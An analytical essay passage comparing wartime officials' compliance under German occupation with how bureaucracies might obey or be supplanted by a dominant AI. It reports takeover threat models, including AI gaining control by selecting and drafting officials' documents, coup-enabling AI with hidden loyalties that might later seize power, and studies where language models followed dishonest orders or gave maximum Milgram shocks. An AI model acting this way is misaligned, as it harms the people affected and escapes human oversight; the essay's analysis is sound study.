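The best evidence that it mattered whether orders came through the usual chain of command is from Belgium, where constables in Brussels and Antwerp followed their own superiors and did opposite things. But every official knew that the German army stood behind the chain of command. The closest case to compliance without the army is the unoccupied zone of France in August 1942, where French police arrested Jews with no German troops nearby. Even there, Vichy was under German pressure and had its own reasons to want the Jewish refugees gone. The familiar chain of command probably explains much of the compliance, but we cannot tell from the historical record how much.

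The occupation cannot show how officials would react to orders from a machine, because the Germans were people and the Hague Regulations gave an occupier recognised powers that no treaty gives to an AI. But a Paris constable in July 1942 took his orders from a French commissioner, not from a German. An AI's orders could likewise reach officials under a minister's signature, and then they would not have to accept the AI as an authority.

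The Germans needed local officials because they had only a few thousand policemen in each country and no substitute for the registers. It is much less clear whether an AI would need local officials, and writers on AI and the state have opposite expectations.

### If the AI works through officials

An AI that could not do everything itself might get human help through orders that look lawful. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how control could shift this way without anyone seizing power. It separates *auctoritas*, the formal right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. Chinese emperors kept the right to decide but often lost practical control to whoever handled their paperwork. Tang emperors, for instance, used palace eunuchs to get urgent military orders past a slow civil service, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first.

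An AI system could gain similar influence by selecting the documents an official reads and drafting the decision he signs. Checking a polished draft against the files takes far longer than approving it, so a busy official will tend to approve it. Niu points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud. Case officers could review a flagged file, but in practice they could hardly overcome the presumption of guilt that came with the flag. The algorithm had no aims of its own, and people had designed the harsh policy around it, but officials still treated its label as settled, much as Dutch policemen treated the J on an identity card.

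When Frederiks banned the appointment of Jews in September 1940, his circular opened by citing a German instruction, so readers could see where the order came from. If an AI drafted an order and a minister signed it, readers might not be able to tell that it came from the AI.

Niu also tests the argument statistically, using 80 yearly observations from ten democracies between 2016 and 2024. After a country's public services became more digital, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there. This could mean that digital administrations make failures less visible, or that they have fewer of them. Niu accepts that the data cannot show which, and calls the exercise a "plausibility probe". The main estimate also misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The historical and administrative cases support the argument better than these figures do.

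Several recent experiments directly test whether people will follow an AI's instructions. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans twenty coins on a screen, each worth ten cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants kept whatever was left when they pressed a button. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took twelve seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule. When participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen it, 64.3 per cent obeyed, compared with 63.9 per cent when another participant in online studies had chosen it.

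This suggests that many people follow a rule without caring much who made it. But breaking the rule harmed nobody, and following it only cost participants money. Participants may also have felt that they were obeying the researchers, who presented the rule in both cases.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a moral choice, giving 165 people in Russia dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors and answered after four of them had agreed on an answer that most people would reject. Others heard a synthetic voice, which they believed was an AI, give the same kind of answer, either alone or with a sentence or two of reasons. On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the scores were 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that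 gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. A short justification therefore gave one machine nearly as much influence as a unanimous group of people, at least over hypothetical cases.

In *When Humans Obey AI*, which covers six studies with 972 people, a chatbot told participants to cheat in a die-rolling game. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about deferring to AI cheated more. This shows that people differ in how readily they obey an AI, but not that they obey it as readily as they would a person. In some workplace experiments, employees were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one.

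Together, these results make it hard to argue that people would refuse an order simply because a machine gave it. But they are poor evidence about whether someone would arrest a family on such an order, because none of the participants held an official post, had months to get used to the work, or faced the person who would suffer.

### If the AI replaces them

A dominant AI might instead need officials less and less, until their refusal stopped mattering. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and soldiers. A government has to be careful with its security forces, which could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and policemen can also refuse particular orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and if AI did this work, the government would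 have less reason to fear being overthrown or having its orders refused.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate with AI to save money, work faster and avoid falling behind rival states.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, examines how people such as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies could deliberately use AI to seize power. Today even a dictator relies on civil servants and soldiers. Forethought argues that a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to him alone, and that strikes and civil disobedience might then fail because AI could also do the strikers' jobs.

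Applying this to a dominant AI requires the further assumption that the AI itself directs the automated workforce. In one scenario Forethought mentions, someone stages a coup with AI systems that only appear to share his goals, and these systems could later take power from him. Officials would lose the same leverage whether a person or an AI gave the orders.

*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in The Atlantic, makes a similar point about ordinary changes of government. The number of civil servants and their long careers slow any new leader who wants to change what the state does. If AI did their work, a leader could turn a welfare programme against a particular group with "a single prompt change".

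This expectation depends on the replacements being more obedient than people, and the evidence so far suggests they could be. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (2025), by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In two of them, people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls or taxable income for them. Human agents followed fully dishonest instructions about die rolls 42 per cent of the time, although they could earn a bonus for complying. The language model GPT-4 followed them 93 per cent of the time. In the tax task, the rates were 26 per cent for human agents and 61 per cent for GPT-4.

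Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa had AI agents play the "teacher" in Milgram's obedience experiment. According to his interview in CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, his team ran the test 80 times with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. In 79 per cent of the runs, the agent went up to 450 volts. When asked afterwards, the agents rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, also got models to give the strongest shock.

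There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Milgram's experiment is famous, so the models may have recognised it and reproduced the known result. When a model in Ben-Zion's study refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine it was human. Köbis and his colleagues used models that are now old, and those models complied with requests to cheat much less when the prompt explicitly banned cheating. A developer can train a model to refuse, but *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that such limits usually bind only a system's users, and its designers can change them. The designers could therefore remove a model's refusals overnight everywhere it is used, whereas nobody could have changed the consciences of policemen across the Netherlands that quickly.

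The Germans had too few Dutch auxiliaries to easily replace a whole city's police force, but an AI that could copy itself would not have this shortage.

The two expectations may describe different periods. The Dutch secretaries-general lost most of their leverage once their officials had dismissed Jewish civil servants and registered the Jewish population. Officials under a dominant AI could lose theirs in the same way. While the AI still needed them, their routine compliance could help build the systems that later made them unnecessary.

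### How far governments have gone

The most detailed official figures come from the United States, where federal agencies must list their uses of AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's 1,757. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had earlier found that uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

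Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 uses by April 2026, according to *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. They classed 445 as "high-impact", meaning the system can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for someone. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55.

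A researcher who studied the inventory told FedScoop that the growth partly reflects better reporting. But the list is incomplete. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to list every use of common commercial software. Agencies only have to certify that such uses exist, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt even from that. The public figures are therefore least informative about the military and intelligence services, where Kulveit and colleagues think human refusal matters most.

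This doesn't mean that an AI governs any part of the United States. A tool that summarises documents counts as one use, and so does one that helps decide a veteran's benefits. But 445 high-impact uses are enough to make acting on a system's output an ordinary part of some officials' work.

### Ethics sinks

Under the occupation, officials passed responsibility up to superiors or down to subordinates. Romsée and Schuind forwarded von Falkenhausen's letter "for information", and the Paris constables' instructions made the commissioner answerable for the arrests. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes how officials could also pass responsibility to AI.

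Schmitz and Bryson start from Weber's official, who gives up much of his own judgment and in return carries little blame for what he does in office. This works only if someone higher up can answer for the decision. A person can because he fears losing his post or his freedom, but an AI system cannot, since its operators can delete it or remove whatever makes it respond to a penalty. If officials and the public still treat the AI as responsible, they blame something that cannot be held to account. Schmitz and Bryson call this an ethics sink, a gap in responsibility that people miss because they have mistaken the machine for a moral agent.

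People do seem inclined to make this mistake. *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, a set of psychological studies, reports that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. People may therefore be especially likely to shift blame onto systems that talk like colleagues.

The Max Planck studies suggest that people become less honest as this distance grows. When people reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest. About 75 per cent were honest when they wrote exact rules for a machine to follow, and around half were when they chose the data to train it on. When they only had to set a goal, somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 12 to 16 per cent were honest. Setting a goal let them get the machine to cheat without telling it to, whereas Bousquet's circulars to the prefects were far more explicit.

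As a result, a court might find it harder to trace responsibility. Papon's judges had letters with his signature and still struggled to establish who had ordered the removal of the children. In an office that relied on AI drafts, a court might find only the name of an official who had approved a text he could not realistically check. Schmitz and Bryson borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system he could not control.

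They argue that AI doesn't have to produce ethics sinks, which result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution. They ask governments to keep a clear line of human accountability, make sure officials can verify what a system produces, and use AI only where it harms neither the faithful application of the law nor the long-term stability of the state. Hartzog and Silbey are far more pessimistic in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They believe that AI systems by their nature wear down expertise and short-circuit decisions, and call these systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

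The wartime record fits Schmitz and Bryson's view better on this point, since officials lost track of responsibility using only typewriters and card indexes, and clear rules sometimes prevented this. But their remedy works only while the people in charge want accountability. They recognise this, and recommend testing whether a hostile new government or an "invading force" could quickly turn an AI-assisted bureaucracy against its constitutional purpose. The Dutch government did not test its excellent population register for this risk in 1939.

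### Which safeguards does the history support?

Legal limits helped when they were already in place and named particular acts. Vossen could cite his booklet against the firearm searches, and the Belgian notaries could cite article 46. The Dutch 1937 Instructions were worded so generally that officials could read them as an order to carry on, and the explicit ban from London came after most of the deportations. This is a reason to have public rules that list what no AI system may order and no official may carry out, such as sorting people by religion or ancestry. But law alone has limits. The Danish constitution that shielded Jews did not stop the government from imprisoning communists.

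A right to refuse is valuable, but it has little effect by itself. Few of Major Trapp's policemen accepted his offer to excuse them at Józefów, and Antwerp's leaders ignored the chance to refuse that von Falkenhausen's letter gave them. Refusal worked in Brussels because the mayor and the prosecutor ordered it. Human reviewers allowed to overrule an AI would similarly need superiors who expect them to do so, and enough time to examine each file.

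It also helped that officials did not all respond the same way. Officials in Brussels could refuse orders that those in Antwerp accepted, and one Paris district commissioner could warn Jews while another hunted them. Schmitz and Bryson worry that AI would reduce this variety, since the same few systems would advise or replace officials everywhere. Forethought's proposal that governments buy military AI from several suppliers would preserve a little of that variety. Forethought also wants AI systems to be required to follow the law and checked for hidden loyalties.

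The case for refusing at the registration stage is strong, but the evidence is indirect because hardly any official in the Netherlands or Belgium tried it. Registers were the one thing the occupiers could not easily produce themselves, and officials risked less by refusing in 1941 than they did two years later. The Germans had no official list of Jews in Denmark, but Jews there had other advantages too, so the missing list explains only part of why most of them survived.

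Modern states would find this safeguard hard to copy. They already hold detailed records on nearly everyone, and an AI with access to those records could compile a list without asking any clerk to fill out a form. Officials would have to refuse earlier, when someone asks them to link the databases or give the system access. That request would probably look even more harmless than the one-guilder registration form did.

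### Where the comparison is weakest

Dutch and Belgian officials in 1940 knew they were working for an enemy. The Belgian booklet told officials to stop if a task was incompatible with fidelity to the fatherland, which is a usable test under foreign occupation. A dominant AI might have no visible foreign enemy behind it, and its orders could come from the officials' own elected government. That is closer to Vichy France or Hungary, where police made mass arrests for a native government, so the Dutch and Belgian cases may understate how readily officials would comply. But a country without an occupying army might still have a free press, courts and elections, any of which could stop an order before it reached officials.

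The officials could also see at least part of what the Germans wanted, because one anti-Jewish measure followed another. An AI's aims might be hidden, or they might be good. Officials who carried out its orders would not necessarily be doing wrong, and they might have no way to tell whether they were.

The prospect of a German defeat made many officials, and eventually the Dutch railway workers, less cooperative. Under a dominant AI there might be no liberation to wait for. Forethought thinks that even human coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. If officials didn't expect the regime to end, careerism would keep encouraging them to comply.

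An official in 1942 could also seek advice from someone other than the occupier, such as a clergyman. An official who used AI to find the relevant law, summarise the facts and judge whether an order was valid might be consulting the same system that issued the order. Venerina and colleagues found that an AI's answers carried more weight when it explained them, and a dominant AI could give a tailored explanation to every official who hesitated. Independent advice does not always help, though, as the bishop's answer to the four Rotterdam inspectors showed.
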